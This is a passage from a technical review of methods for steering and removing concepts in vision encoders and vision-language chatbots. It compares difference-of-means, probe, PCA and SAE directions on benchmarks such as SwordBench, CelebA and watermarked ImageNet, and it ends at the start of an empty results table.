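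### Collateral damage

Removing a concept should ideally have no effect on images that never had it. Collateral damage (CD) is the accuracy lost on those images:

CD = Acc(before steering) − Acc(after steering), for images without the concept

If accuracy on photographs without a watermark falls from 90% to 87%, CD is 3 points. The measure doesn't need counterfactual pairs, so it also works for concepts such as mustaches.

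CD measures net change, so if steering corrects five predictions and makes five correct ones wrong, CD is zero even though ten predictions changed. Reporting the share of changed predictions alongside CD would reveal this. CD is negative when steering improves accuracy, but Zaigrajew and colleagues report absolute values in their main results for faces and skin lesions, so readers can't tell a gain of two points from a loss of two points.

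CD's most serious weakness is that a direction that does nothing gets a perfect score. For any representation of 768 numbers, projecting out a random direction removes on average 1/768 (0.13%) of its squared length, which will rarely change a label. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, PCA and LAT found directions that detected "land" and "water" with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54, no better than guessing. Projecting them out lowered accuracy by at most 0.28 points.

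Measures of concept change fail in the opposite way. Replacing every representation with zeros removes every concept, and adding a very large multiple of v can make a judge detect the concept in every image, but both edits destroy the information that other tasks need. A score for either concept change or accuracy therefore means little without the other.

### Two early-warning measures

Zaigrajew and colleagues also propose two measures that estimate the risk of side effects without a downstream classifier. Maximum similarity (MS) is the highest cosine similarity between a concept's direction and any other concept's direction from the same method. For directions of length 1,

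MS(c) = max over j ≠ c of v_c·v_j

Cross-concept robustness (CCR) measures how well v_c still detects its concept after someone removes another one:

CCR(c) = min over j ≠ c of AUC(c after projecting out v_j) / AUC(c)

Suppose "smiling" has an AUC of 0.90 and the only other concepts are "mouth open" and "eyeglasses". If the AUC falls to 0.72 after projecting out "mouth open" and stays at 0.90 after projecting out "eyeglasses", CCR is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8.

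The two measures have a simple connection. Projecting out v_j changes the reading along v_c from v_c·h to

v_c·h − (v_c·v_j)(v_j·h)

The more similar the two directions are, the more of concept j's reading gets subtracted. Whether this makes c harder to detect depends on how j's reading varies between images with c and images without it, so high similarity suggests a risk of harm but doesn't prove it. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that, for the SVM directions on CelebA, detection suffered only when two directions were very similar. They also found that the effect isn't symmetric, so removing one concept may hurt detection of a second more than removing the second hurts detection of the first.

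MS doesn't penalize nearly opposite directions, because it takes the highest similarity and theirs is negative. With CLIP, for example, the SVM directions for "land" and "water" in Waterbirds have a cosine of −0.70, which would be an excellent MS score. But projection removes a direction regardless of sign, so removing "land" also removes much of "water". Zaigrajew and colleagues report absolute values for this data set, and using them throughout would fix the problem.

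MS also tends to rise with the number of concepts, since each new one adds another chance of a close match. A score over 39 face attributes therefore isn't comparable with one over four features of skin photographs. MS can also be high when collateral damage is low. On CelebA with DINOv2, an SAE version of AurA produced nearly identical directions for different concepts, with an average MS of 1.00, but collateral damage was only 0.01 points.

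CCR can be high even when a direction can't detect its concept. If a direction has an AUC of 0.5 both before and after the other concept is removed, its CCR is 1. The PCA directions for "land" and "water" in DINOv2 had this score. A direction whose AUC falls from 0.90 to chance still has a CCR of 0.56. Subtracting 0.5 from both AUCs before dividing would change that 0.56 to 0, but the ratio would be unstable for directions that start near chance. CCR can also exceed 1 when removing another concept makes the first one easier to detect.

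Both measures cover only the concepts on the list. A direction for "ruler" may overlap heavily with the features that distinguish malignant lesions, but MS and CCR can't detect this unless someone has also found directions for those features.

### Reporting concept change and accuracy together

One good way to report both concept change and accuracy is to plot them against each other at several steering strengths. Each method then gives a curve, with one point per strength. Simai and colleagues do this when removing gender from a language model's representations of biographies. They plot how well one classifier can still detect gender against how well another can predict the person's profession. One method is clearly better than another if it has higher accuracy at every level of concept change. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much change the user needs.

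A curve also avoids the unfairness of comparing methods at the same α. In this invented example, accuracy before steering is 80%:

| α | Method A: success | Method A: accuracy | Method B: success | Method B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 79% | 40% | 79% |
| 2 | 40% | 77% | 65% | 74% |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 85% | 62% |

At every α above 1, method A preserves more accuracy than B, but only because it changes the concept less. When both methods have a 40% success rate, B keeps 79% accuracy and A keeps 77%. Projection has no strength to vary, but a researcher can get a similar curve by using h − β(v·h)v, which removes a fraction β of the reading, and raising β from 0 to 1.

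If there isn't room for a curve, researchers can report accuracy or side effects at a matched level of concept change. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* does this for a chatbot that accepts pictures. For each method, the researchers chose the steering strength that changed the model's yes-or-no answer about an attribute in 40% of attempts. They then asked the model about unrelated attributes and the object's name. The table compares three ways of finding the steering direction, each using 16 images with the attribute and 16 without it. DaP, the study's own method, computes the direction from how small changes in the image vectors affect the language model's answer.

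| Direction | Unrelated answers that flipped | Object names that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| DaP | 2.6% | 4.7% |

All three methods have the same success rate, so weaker steering can't explain DaP's smaller side effects. But the comparison is also somewhat circular, because DaP derives its direction from the same model that judges the results, which gives it an advantage. The researchers reduced this advantage by using a different question for the test than for finding the direction. A judge based on a different model would reduce it further.

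Matching also requires choosing a level, and the ranking at 40% may not hold at 90%. Some methods may never reach the higher level, which is worth reporting. Researchers should choose each method's strength on validation images and measure the results on new ones. Otherwise, the method with the most settings to try has more chances to look good by luck.

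## Which methods remove a concept with the least damage?

In SwordBench, a benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, projecting out the weights of a linear SVM usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs much less than projecting out the difference of means. On the benchmark's counterfactual pairs, however, the difference of means does more to restore the labels that the concept had changed. Much of this reversal seems to depend on what else differs between images with the concept and images without it.

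### What the benchmark compares

The benchmark covers a large CLIP encoder and smaller versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. All three encoders produce a summary vector of 768 numbers. For each concept, the researchers use each method to compute a direction from up to 500 images with the concept and equally many without it. They then project each direction out of the test images' summary vectors and pass the results to a classifier.

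The results list 16 methods, but only 13 are distinct. FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV are the same method as the difference of means, and the SAE version of FastCAV is the same as the SAE version of the difference of means. Six of the 13 use an SAE. For S&P TopK, PCA and the SAE version of AurA, the researchers tried two variants and reported whichever did better overall, which gives these methods a small advantage.

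| Images | Concepts removed | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 39 attributes, such as "mustache" and "smiling" | Male or female |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers | Benign or malignant |
| Waterbirds | Land and water backgrounds | Landbird or waterbird |
| Counteranimal | Backgrounds such as water and snow | Kind of animal |
| ImageNet photographs with watermarks | A printed word, such as "husky" | One of ten classes |
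| ImageNet photographs with corruptions | Noise and blur | One of the same ten classes |

Only the watermarks and corruptions come as counterfactual pairs. The researchers report steering disparity for these, which is the share of the lost accuracy that steering fails to restore. For faces and skin lesions, they report collateral damage, which is the accuracy lost on images that never had the concept. They don't measure how much of the concept is left in the face and lesion images after projection, so low collateral damage can mean either that projection removed the concept precisely or that it hardly removed it at all.

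### Faces and skin lesions

The table shows collateral damage in percentage points, averaged over the concepts. The skin-lesion figures include the reported margins of two standard errors. The AUC column gives the range of average detection AUC on CelebA across the three encoders.

| Method | AUC, CelebA | CelebA: CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Skin lesions: CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
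| Linear SVM | 0.88–0.91 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 4.14 ± 3.63 | 1.55 ± 2.26 | 1.67 ± 2.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88–0.91 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 1.27 | 4.65 ± 3.98 | 2.30 ± 2.75 | 1.76 ± 2.63 |
| S&P TopK | 0.80–0.85 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 1.95 ± 1.56 | 0.72 ± 2.03 | 0.62 ± 1.34 |
| SAS | 0.79–0.85 | 5.69 | 3.70 | 5.70 | 1.25 ± 8.64 | 2.92 ± 6.50 | 2.03 ± 4.86 |
| AurA | 0.83–0.87 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.76 ± 4.58 | 6.13 ± 4.46 | 3.35 ± 5.45 |
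| AurA on SAE codes | 0.81–0.86 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.73 ± 4.71 | 1.23 ± 1.47 | 0.43 ± 4.28 |
| Difference of means | 0.83–0.86 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 4.36 ± 8.19 | 9.02 ± 6.67 | 7.70 ± 10.6 |
| PCA | 0.68–0.75 | 49.5 | 8.26 | 32.9 | 2.50 ± 1.80 | 12.9 ± 4.11 | 1.91 ± 3.62 |
| LAT | 0.56–0.66 | 33.9 | 2.77 | 25.1 | 2.70 ± 1.62 | 9.96 ± 5.11 | 1.27 ± 3.07 |

On CelebA, removing a concept with the difference of means lowers accuracy by 11 to 18 points, compared with at most a third of a point for the SVM and less than half a point for S&P TopK. Taking the difference of means in an SAE's code does about as much damage, 10.4 to 17.7 points. PCA does even worse on CLIP, where it lowers accuracy by 49.5 points. That leaves the classifier at about 50% accuracy at best, the same as guessing between two labels.

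The skin-lesion results are much less certain because they average only four concepts. The dataset has labels for eight, but four appear in too few training images. With four values, a 95% interval needs a margin of about 3.2 standard errors, so the margins in the table are too narrow. The test set is also small, with 772 images in all and 230 without a ruler. The SVM's average damage of 1.55 points on DINOv2 corresponds to between four and seven images per concept.

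Some of these averages also include gains in accuracy, which cancel part of the damage. S&P TopK on DINOv2 averages 0.72 ± 2.03. If all four numbers behind that average were zero or higher, two standard errors couldn't exceed twice the average, so removing at least one of the four concepts must have raised accuracy. The same is true of SAS on all three encoders. These low averages are therefore weak evidence that the two methods don't affect clean images. On skin lesions, the difference of means still has a higher average than the SVM for every encoder, but the two are almost equal for CLIP.

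### Why the difference of means is so costly on CelebA

On CelebA, the classifier tells men from women, and many of the attributes are strongly tied to gender. Almost all the faces with a mustache are male, so the difference of means for "mustache" contains about 60% of the difference between men and women, as calculated earlier. The difference of means for "eyeglasses" contains about 40%, because 79% of the training faces with glasses are male, compared with 39% of the rest.

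A simple model shows what projection then does. Suppose a mustache adds a vector a to the representation, being male adds a vector g at right angles to a, and the share of men differs by s between the two sets of images. The difference of means is

δ = a + sg

Projecting it out shrinks the gap between men and women along g to a fraction

1 / (1 + s²r²), where r = |g|/|a|

For a mustache, s is 0.6, so 74% of the gender gap remains if g is as long as a, 41% if it is twice as long, and 24% if it is three times as long. Removing a subtle attribute from faces can destroy most of the information about gender, because gender can make up most of the attribute's direction.

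Gender is less useful to a trained probe, because about four in ten of the images without a mustache show men, and a probe that relied on gender alone would misclassify them. Once the probe's weights respond to the mustache itself, gender adds little evidence. The resulting directions overlap much less than those from the difference of means. On DINOv2, the average maximum similarity, which is the cosine with the closest other concept, is 0.17 for the SVM, 0.30 for logistic regression and 0.82 for the difference of means. Logistic regression also does somewhat more damage than the SVM.

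The damage varies a lot between the 39 attributes, as we would expect if gender is the cause. The reported margins imply a standard deviation of about 12 to 17 points, roughly as large as the average damage.

Waterbirds also tests this explanation, because the researchers chose images that hold the type of bird constant. The difference of means should therefore not contain the type of bird, which is what the classifier predicts. With CLIP, removing "land" and "water" changed accuracy by 3.38 and 1.93 points for the difference of means, compared with 5.63 and 4.73 for the SVM. With SigLIP, the difference of means also had the smaller effect, at 6.73 and 2.42 points against 11.6 and 2.52. The SVM had the smaller effect only with DINOv2. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is limited because it covers only two concepts, one of which has just 56 training images on one side. Some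 of the changes may also be improvements, because removing a misleading background can correct mistakes.

Overlap between directions can't fully explain the damage. AurA's directions for CelebA overlap about as much as the difference-of-means directions do, with average maximum similarities of 0.78 to 0.85, and they detect the attributes about equally well. Yet AurA does only 0.24 to 0.62 points of damage. This may be because AurA ignores every coordinate that the concept lowers and weights the rest by how well they separate the two groups rather than by how far they move. The benchmark doesn't test which of these differences matters. The shift from projecting to zero may also add to the damage.

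### An experiment with overlapping concepts

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied the same problem in two older convolutional networks trained on CelebA. They started with the difference of means. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had similar directions, while those that rarely occur together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had opposite ones.

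They then built a case where they controlled the overlap. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network learning to recognise blond hair would also learn to use the timestamp. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The box is equivalent to gender in the mustache example, since its only connection with the timestamp is that the two tend to appear together.

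Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on photographs with a timestamp but sharply lowered it on clean ones. Erogullari and colleagues then trained the directions for all the concepts together, penalizing the squared cosine between every pair. The adjusted timestamp direction gave good accuracy on both sets. It did less damage and also repaired more of the mistakes, so weak removal can't explain the lower damage. The original damage can't come from shifting readings to zero either, because the edit moves them to an average.

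The penalty has to stay moderate, because one that is too strong makes the directions perfectly orthogonal but unable to detect their concepts. Even at a reasonable strength, it made detection worse for some concepts, such as "young", while improving it for others, most of all "pale skin". Concepts may also genuinely overlap, as beard and mustache do, and forcing their directions apart then discards information they share.

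### Low damage can mean weak removal

S&P TopK, the SVM and the SAE version of AurA do the least damage on CelebA, but there is reason to doubt that any of them really removes the concept.

Projecting out a classifier's weights can leave the concept easy to detect from other coordinates, as the earlier two-coordinate example showed. This could happen with the SVM, and the benchmark doesn't train a new probe on the steered faces to check. S&P TopK may also leave some of the concept behind. When Bărbălau and colleagues removed gender from CLIP's representations of CelebA faces, the version that kept hair colour detectable reduced the gender imbalance less than half as much as the version that didn't. S&P TopK is also a poorer detector than the SVM on CLIP, with an average AUC of 0.80 against 0.90.

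On DINOv2, the SAE version of AurA does the least damage of any method, although its directions for different attributes are nearly identical. These directions still detect their attributes with an average AUC of 0.81.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every face has a reading of 10 along some direction u, and a smile adds 1 along a direction c at right angles to u. Both have length 1. A method returns

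v = 0.995u + 0.1c

Unsmiling faces have a reading of 9.95 along v and smiling faces 10.05, so v detects smiles perfectly. Projection subtracts 0.1 times the reading from the coordinate along c, which leaves smiling faces at −0.005 and unsmiling ones at −0.995. The gap between them shrinks only from 1 to 0.99, so projection removes almost none of the smile. If another concept's direction also consists mostly of u, its cosine with v is about 0.99.

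If the SAE version of AurA works like this on DINOv2, it does no damage because it removes almost nothing. The sample-size results also suggest this, since its direction barely changed with more than 10 images per set, as one would expect if most of it had little to do with the concept. Training a new probe on the steered vectors would test this explanation.

### Watermarks

Watermarks let the researchers check whether removal worked, because they know how the classifier labels the same photograph without the watermark. To make the classifier easy to mislead, they printed each class's name on copies of its photographs during training, so the classifier learned to rely on the text. They then tested it on photographs of cats with the word "husky" printed on them and goldfish with the word "church".

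Each class has only 50 test photographs, so even large percentages correspond to few mistakes. "Husky" lowered accuracy on cats by 42 points (21 photographs) with CLIP and 16 points (8 photographs) with SigLIP. "Church" lowered accuracy on goldfish by 24 points (12 photographs) with CLIP and 12 points (6 photographs) with SigLIP. DINOv2 has no results here because the watermarks don't affect it.

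The table gives steering disparity for directions learned from 500 counterfactual pairs across all ten classes. The last column gives the sum of the four values, expressed as a number of photographs. Without steering, the total is 47.

| Method | Cats, CLIP | Cats, SigLIP | Goldfish, CLIP | Goldfish, SigLIP | Net mistakes left, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P TopK | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 32 |
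| Linear SVM | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 30 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 26 |
| Difference of means | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 12 |
| SAS | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 11 |
| Difference of medians | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 10 |
| AurA | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 10 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1 |
| PCA | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 50 |

The SVM and S&P TopK, which looked best on faces, rank near the bottom here. The SVM leaves about 30 of the 47 mistakes and S&P TopK about 32, while the difference of means leaves 12 and LAT only one. But the SVM detected the watermark better than LAT did, with an AUC of 0.99 or higher in all four tests, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for LAT.

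The difference of means does so much better here than on faces because the paired sets contain the same photographs, so the direction has no confounder in it. Removing it also does almost no damage on clean photographs. With SigLIP and "church", the collateral damage was 0.08 points, or two photographs lost across five runs of 500 photographs each, and there was little or none in the other three tests.

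The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds but used the same test photographs each time, so the narrow margins they report measure how much the direction varies, not how well the methods would do on other cats. On CLIP's cats, the SVM leaves about nine more mistakes than the difference of means, a substantial gap. But on SigLIP's goldfish, the methods excluding PCA differ by at most three photographs, and one photograph changes the disparity by 0.17.

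LAT's success depends on pairing each watermarked photograph with a clean copy of itself. When the researchers used different photographs for the watermarked and clean sets, LAT's disparity rose to between 1.3 and 3.6, so steering caused more mistakes than it fixed. The difference of means hardly changed and still left about 12 of the 47, because it averages each set separately and the pairing doesn't matter. Someone with real counterfactual pairs can try LAT, but without them the difference of means is much safer.

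The SVM improved when its training pairs came only from the affected class, such as cats with and without "husky". It then left about 17 mistakes, compared with 11 for the difference of means and 6 for LAT. Its poor result in the table may therefore come partly from fitting one boundary to ten different kinds of photograph.

Pahde and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which the direction that removed more of a shortcut also did more damage. They printed timestamps on some melanoma photographs, trained classifiers that learned to rely on the timestamps, and then retrained the classifiers with a penalty for depending on the timestamp direction. For the ResNet-18 network, accuracy on test photographs that all had a timestamp was 54% without the correction, 59% with the SVM direction and 73% with the difference of means. On clean photographs, accuracy fell from 84% to 82% with the SVM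 direction and to 76% with the difference of means.

The difference of means didn't always work best. On hand X-rays that the researchers had brightened, the SVM direction raised the same network's accuracy from 48% to 73%, while the difference of means raised it to 67%. These were older convolutional networks, and the correction changed their weights, so the numbers aren't comparable with results from steering a frozen encoder.

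### Noise and blur

Most methods fail on noisy and blurred photographs even though they detect the corruption almost perfectly. The table shows steering disparity, where 1 means steering restored nothing and a higher value means it made things worse.

| Method | Noise: CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Blur: CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.86 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
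| S&P TopK | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| AurA | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| PCA | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| LAT | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.67 | 0.98 | 1.5 |

PCA had the best result in any column, 0.70, which means it restored 30% of the lost accuracy. All the methods worsened CLIP's results on blurred photographs.

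A likely reason is that noise and blur destroy detail, whereas a watermark adds something to the picture. Noise may shift the representations of all photographs in a common direction, which makes noisy photographs easy to detect, but removing that shift doesn't restore the detail the encoder needed to recognise a goldfish. The loss also differs between photographs, and a single direction can't correct for that.

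Zaigrajew and colleagues single out PCA as the leading method on corruptions, in both steering disparity and collateral damage. Their results only partly support this. PCA has the lowest disparity for noise with CLIP and SigLIP, and for blur with CLIP, although its disparity of 1.12 in the blur test means it still did harm. With DINOv2, it has the worst disparity of all 16 methods on both corruptions. It also lost 0.40 points on clean photographs in the DINOv2 noise test, where LAT was the only other method to lose any.

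PCA is similarly erratic on watermarks, which is a risk with any method that doesn't use the concept labels. It restored most of the accuracy with CLIP, but with SigLIP it added mistakes and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 9 points.

### How many images does each method need?

Counterfactual pairs also reduce the number of images needed. On watermarks, the directions from the difference of means and related methods stabilised after 50 to 100 images per set, far fewer than on CelebA, and fastest when the pairs came from a single class. The directions from trained probes were still changing at the limit of 500, so the benchmark results may slightly understate how well probes work with thousands of labelled images.

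Most of the methods take little computing time once the representations are available. On Waterbirds, an SVM took around a second per concept. The SAE version of AurA took about 25 seconds, plus the time needed to train the SAE.

### Does the encoder matter?

The best encoder depends on the dataset and the measure. On CelebA, SigLIP generally had the highest detection scores and the least damage across methods, while CLIP's directions overlapped least. On skin lesions, DINOv2 was best at detection, but SigLIP had less damage. When steering with the difference of means on CelebA, changing the encoder can reduce the damage from 17.6 points to 11.3, but switching to an SVM reduces it far more.

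The comparison can't show which kind of training makes an encoder easier to steer, because the CLIP model is larger than the other two. The SAEs also differ in quality, and their reconstructions are poorest for DINOv2. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest this is why S&P TopK did the least damage on CelebA with CLIP and SigLIP but not with DINOv2.

### Would a nonlinear probe find more?

To test whether linear probes miss part of a concept, the researchers also trained two nonlinear ones: an SVM with a curved boundary and TabPFN, a pretrained network for classifying tabular data. On CelebA, both probes' average detection AUCs were within 0.01 of the linear SVM's for every encoder.

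Zaigrajew and colleagues' linear and nonlinear probes have nearly identical average results, which suggests that a straight boundary detects these concepts about as well as a curved one. This doesn't imply that removing one direction removes everything a curved boundary could use. The averages are better evidence than the reported lack of any statistically significant difference, which is too strong a claim. On CelebA, three of the twelve tests show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. On skin lesions, the test couldn't have detected one at that level, because with only four concepts its p-value can't fall below 0.125.

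### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark tests only removal, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well the methods add a concept. A direction that can be projected out without reducing accuracy might also have no effect when added.

The researchers edit only the final summary vector, so the results don't show how the methods compare in a middle layer. They also remove one concept at a time, except on Counteranimal, where they remove all the backgrounds together. Someone who wants to remove a watermark, a ruler and a skin marker at once can't predict the total damage by adding up the damage from each, because overlapping directions share some of that damage and the remaining directions may change after the first projection.

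## How well do the methods push a representation toward a concept?

The ranking of methods for adding a concept varies between studies. In one study of chatbots that accept pictures, differences of means worked far better than trained probes. In another, probes did better for colours and materials. Only one of the studies below compares SAE features with the difference of means. In that study, the difference of means made the concept appear slightly more often, but SAE features did less damage to the rest of the answer. The studies edit different vectors and use different judges, so their success rates aren't comparable.

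### How many SAE features can change CLIP's output?

Joseph and colleagues measured how strongly a single SAE feature can push CLIP toward a word. They set one feature to a high value in every patch at layer 11 of the image encoder, then compared the resulting image vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words. A softmax turns these similarities into a probability for each word, so the measurement relies on CLIP's own text encoder.

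If P(w) is the probability of word w before steering and P̃(w) the probability after it, the steerability score is

S = average over images of Σ_w (P̃(w) − P(w))²

Suppose the probability starts out spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. If steering moves all of it evenly onto n words, S is about n(1/n)² = 1/n. S is therefore close to 1 for a single word, and the threshold of 0.10 that Joseph and colleagues chose corresponds to about ten words.

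Of 12,000 features tested, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". Many others had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such features may not matter to CLIP's output, may work only in combination with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

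A high score shows that a feature can force a word, but not that it can add a concept to a picture while preserving the rest. The experiment raised each feature to 150, beyond which the output stopped changing, and at that strength the original picture probably has little influence left. The score also doesn't depend on which words gain probability, so a feature that responds to dragons but pushes CLIP toward "carrot" would pass.

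Joseph and colleagues also compared features with neurons, the network's own units. When they sampled 25% of each, the features reached about 550 words (11% of the vocabulary) and the neurons reached about 50 (1%). But the SAE has 49,152 features, while a layer of this CLIP model has 768 or 3,072 neurons, depending on which units one counts, so the features reached 11 times as many words with at least 16 times as many units. This fits their finding that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable.

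Neurons are also a weak baseline. Someone with labelled images of dragons would compute a difference of means or train a probe, and the experiment includes neither. The paper's experiments on suppressing features don't provide this comparison either, because they test removing a concept rather than steering toward it.

### Do features with a single meaning steer well?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, first measured whether each feature responds to one kind of thing, then used features to change what a chatbot reports. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that activate the feature strongly:

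MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The activation aₙ is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the two images' DINOv2 vectors. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on two images of parrots, 0.1 on an image of a ruler, and 0 on all other images. If the parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler image, the score is 0.92/1.2, or 0.77. If the activation on the ruler image is 0.8 instead, the score falls to 0.41.

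To check the score against human judgement, 71 people compared 1,000 pairs of features. They saw the 16 images that most activated each feature and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. Three people judged each pair. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases overall, in 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in all cases when they differed by more than 0.8.

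In CLIP's last layer, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons scored 0.82. Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. An original neuron has a moderate scaled activation for most images, so its score is close to the average similarity of all image pairs, whatever its top images show. An SAE feature is zero for most images, and those images don't count toward its score. The best features are also much better than average. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports an average of only 0.18 for a wide SAE at layer 22, where the best feature scored 1.00.

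Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a chatbot that passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on vectors from CLIP's layer 22, set one feature to a chosen value in every patch, and passed the decoded vectors to the language model. In one example, they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a "pencil" feature, the poem first mentioned the attributes of a pencil, then pencils themselves, and finally nothing but pencils.

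Pach and colleagues also ran a larger test in which LLaVA described a white image in one word while they raised each of 1,000 features in turn. They used CLIP to measure how well the word matched the 16 images that activated the feature most. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of an image and a class name average 0.185, and correct pairs average 0.283. The improvement is 48% of the range between those two averages. They report it as 22% of that range, but 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered score.

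A feature with a clear meaning may still steer the model imprecisely. Their "golden retriever" feature, for example, can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does.

### SAE features against the difference of means

The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a comparison with the difference of means. Pach and colleagues took 100 SAE features and treated what each one responds to as a concept. To insert a concept, they steered LLaVA while it answered ten requests, such as inventing a new holiday. To suppress one, they steered in the opposite direction while LLaVA described images. They used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge the answers.

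| Task | Outcome | SAE feature | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion | Answer followed the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion | Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression | Concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression | Unrelated content survived | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression | Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

Pach and colleagues conclude that SAE directions outperform the difference of means at both tasks. For insertion, this is true only if the answer must also follow the request. The difference of means made the concept appear more often, by 4.4 points, though that gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 answers per method, the gap's standard error is at least 2.2 points, and probably more, because ten answers about the same concept are likely to be similar.

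The insertion results also don't separate the quality of a direction from the strength of the push. The difference of means made the concept appear more often than the SAE did, but its answers followed the request less often. A stronger push would tend to have both effects, so a weaker push along the same direction might have done as well as the SAE. With the difference of means, answers followed the request about equally often whether the concept appeared (67%) or not (65%). The vector therefore seems to disrupt answers generally, rather than only when the concept replaces what was requested.

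The evidence for the SAE is stronger when the goal is to suppress a concept. The SAE and the difference of means removed the concept equally often, but unrelated content survived more than twice as often with the SAE. Even this gap could exist because the push along the difference of means was too strong, if a weaker push would have removed the concept just as often.

The choice of concepts also favours the SAE, because each of the 100 concepts comes from one of its features. Someone who starts with their own concept may not find a matching feature. Across the five concept lists that Kulkarni and colleagues checked, the share of concepts that weren't the best label for any feature ranged from 4% to 72%, and was highest for a list of 20,000 common English words.

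### Adding units for named concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues try to fill these gaps by deleting the weaker SAE features and adding a unit for each user-named concept that the remaining features don't cover. They train each new unit's encoder vector to predict CLIP's score for how well the concept's name fits an image. The encoder vector is in effect a linear probe trained on these scores instead of human labels. They train the decoder vector both to help rebuild the original representation and to produce a representation in which the encoder detects the right concepts again.

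The one-word test described earlier measured steering by raising one unit at a time at CLIP's layer 22. A separate text model scored how well LLaVA's word matched the unit's label, where 1 means a perfect match. One version of the test kept the other units at their values for a white image, and a second version set them to zero.

| Units | Score, white image | Score, other units at zero |
|---|---|---|
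| All features of the original SAE | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.162 | 0.144 |
| Kept features | 0.252 | 0.263 |
| Added units | 0.219 | 0.231 |
| Kept features and added units | 0.250 | 0.261 |

The improvement in the average comes entirely from deleting features, and the added units slightly lower the average. Kulkarni and colleagues used the steering score to decide which features to delete, so the average of the rest was bound to rise. The more useful finding is that the added units steer somewhat better than the average feature of the original SAE, and they do so for concepts the kept features lack.

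The gains were smaller with other systems. In a version of LLaVA that uses DINOv2, the white-image score rose from 0.177 to 0.189. In UnCLIP, which generates a new image from CLIP's representation of an old one, the score rose from 0.654 to 0.664. The UnCLIP score measures how closely the generated image resembles the images that most activate the unit, so it isn't on the same scale as the LLaVA scores. In each case the baseline was the original SAE. A comparison with a probe or a difference of means on the same named concepts would show whether the added units are worth training.

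### Swapping one concept for another

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared probes with averages by replacing one concept with another. If v_A and v_B are directions of length 1 for the old and new concepts, the edit is

h − (v_A·h)v_A + (v_A·h)v_B

This method projects out "red", for example, and adds the same amount of "blue". It was applied to every vector that the image encoder passes to the language model in the chatbots Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Success was measured by the steered chatbot's own answers.

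The first method trains a linear probe for each concept, and the second subtracts the overall average vector from the concept's average. If the overall average includes the concept's vectors, the second method gives a multiple of the difference of means, by the same algebra as for FastCAV. The third method uses PCA to find the few dimensions in which the probe directions for all the concepts mainly vary, then projects each probe direction onto those dimensions.

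All the directions came from computer-drawn shapes, but two of the three tests used photographs. In the colour test, the chatbot had to name the new colour of an object in a photograph, such as blue for a red rose steered toward blue. In the test with drawn shapes, it had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still report a third object that was meant to stay the same. In the shape test, it had to name the shape of an object in a photograph. The table shows success rates.

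| Test | Direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
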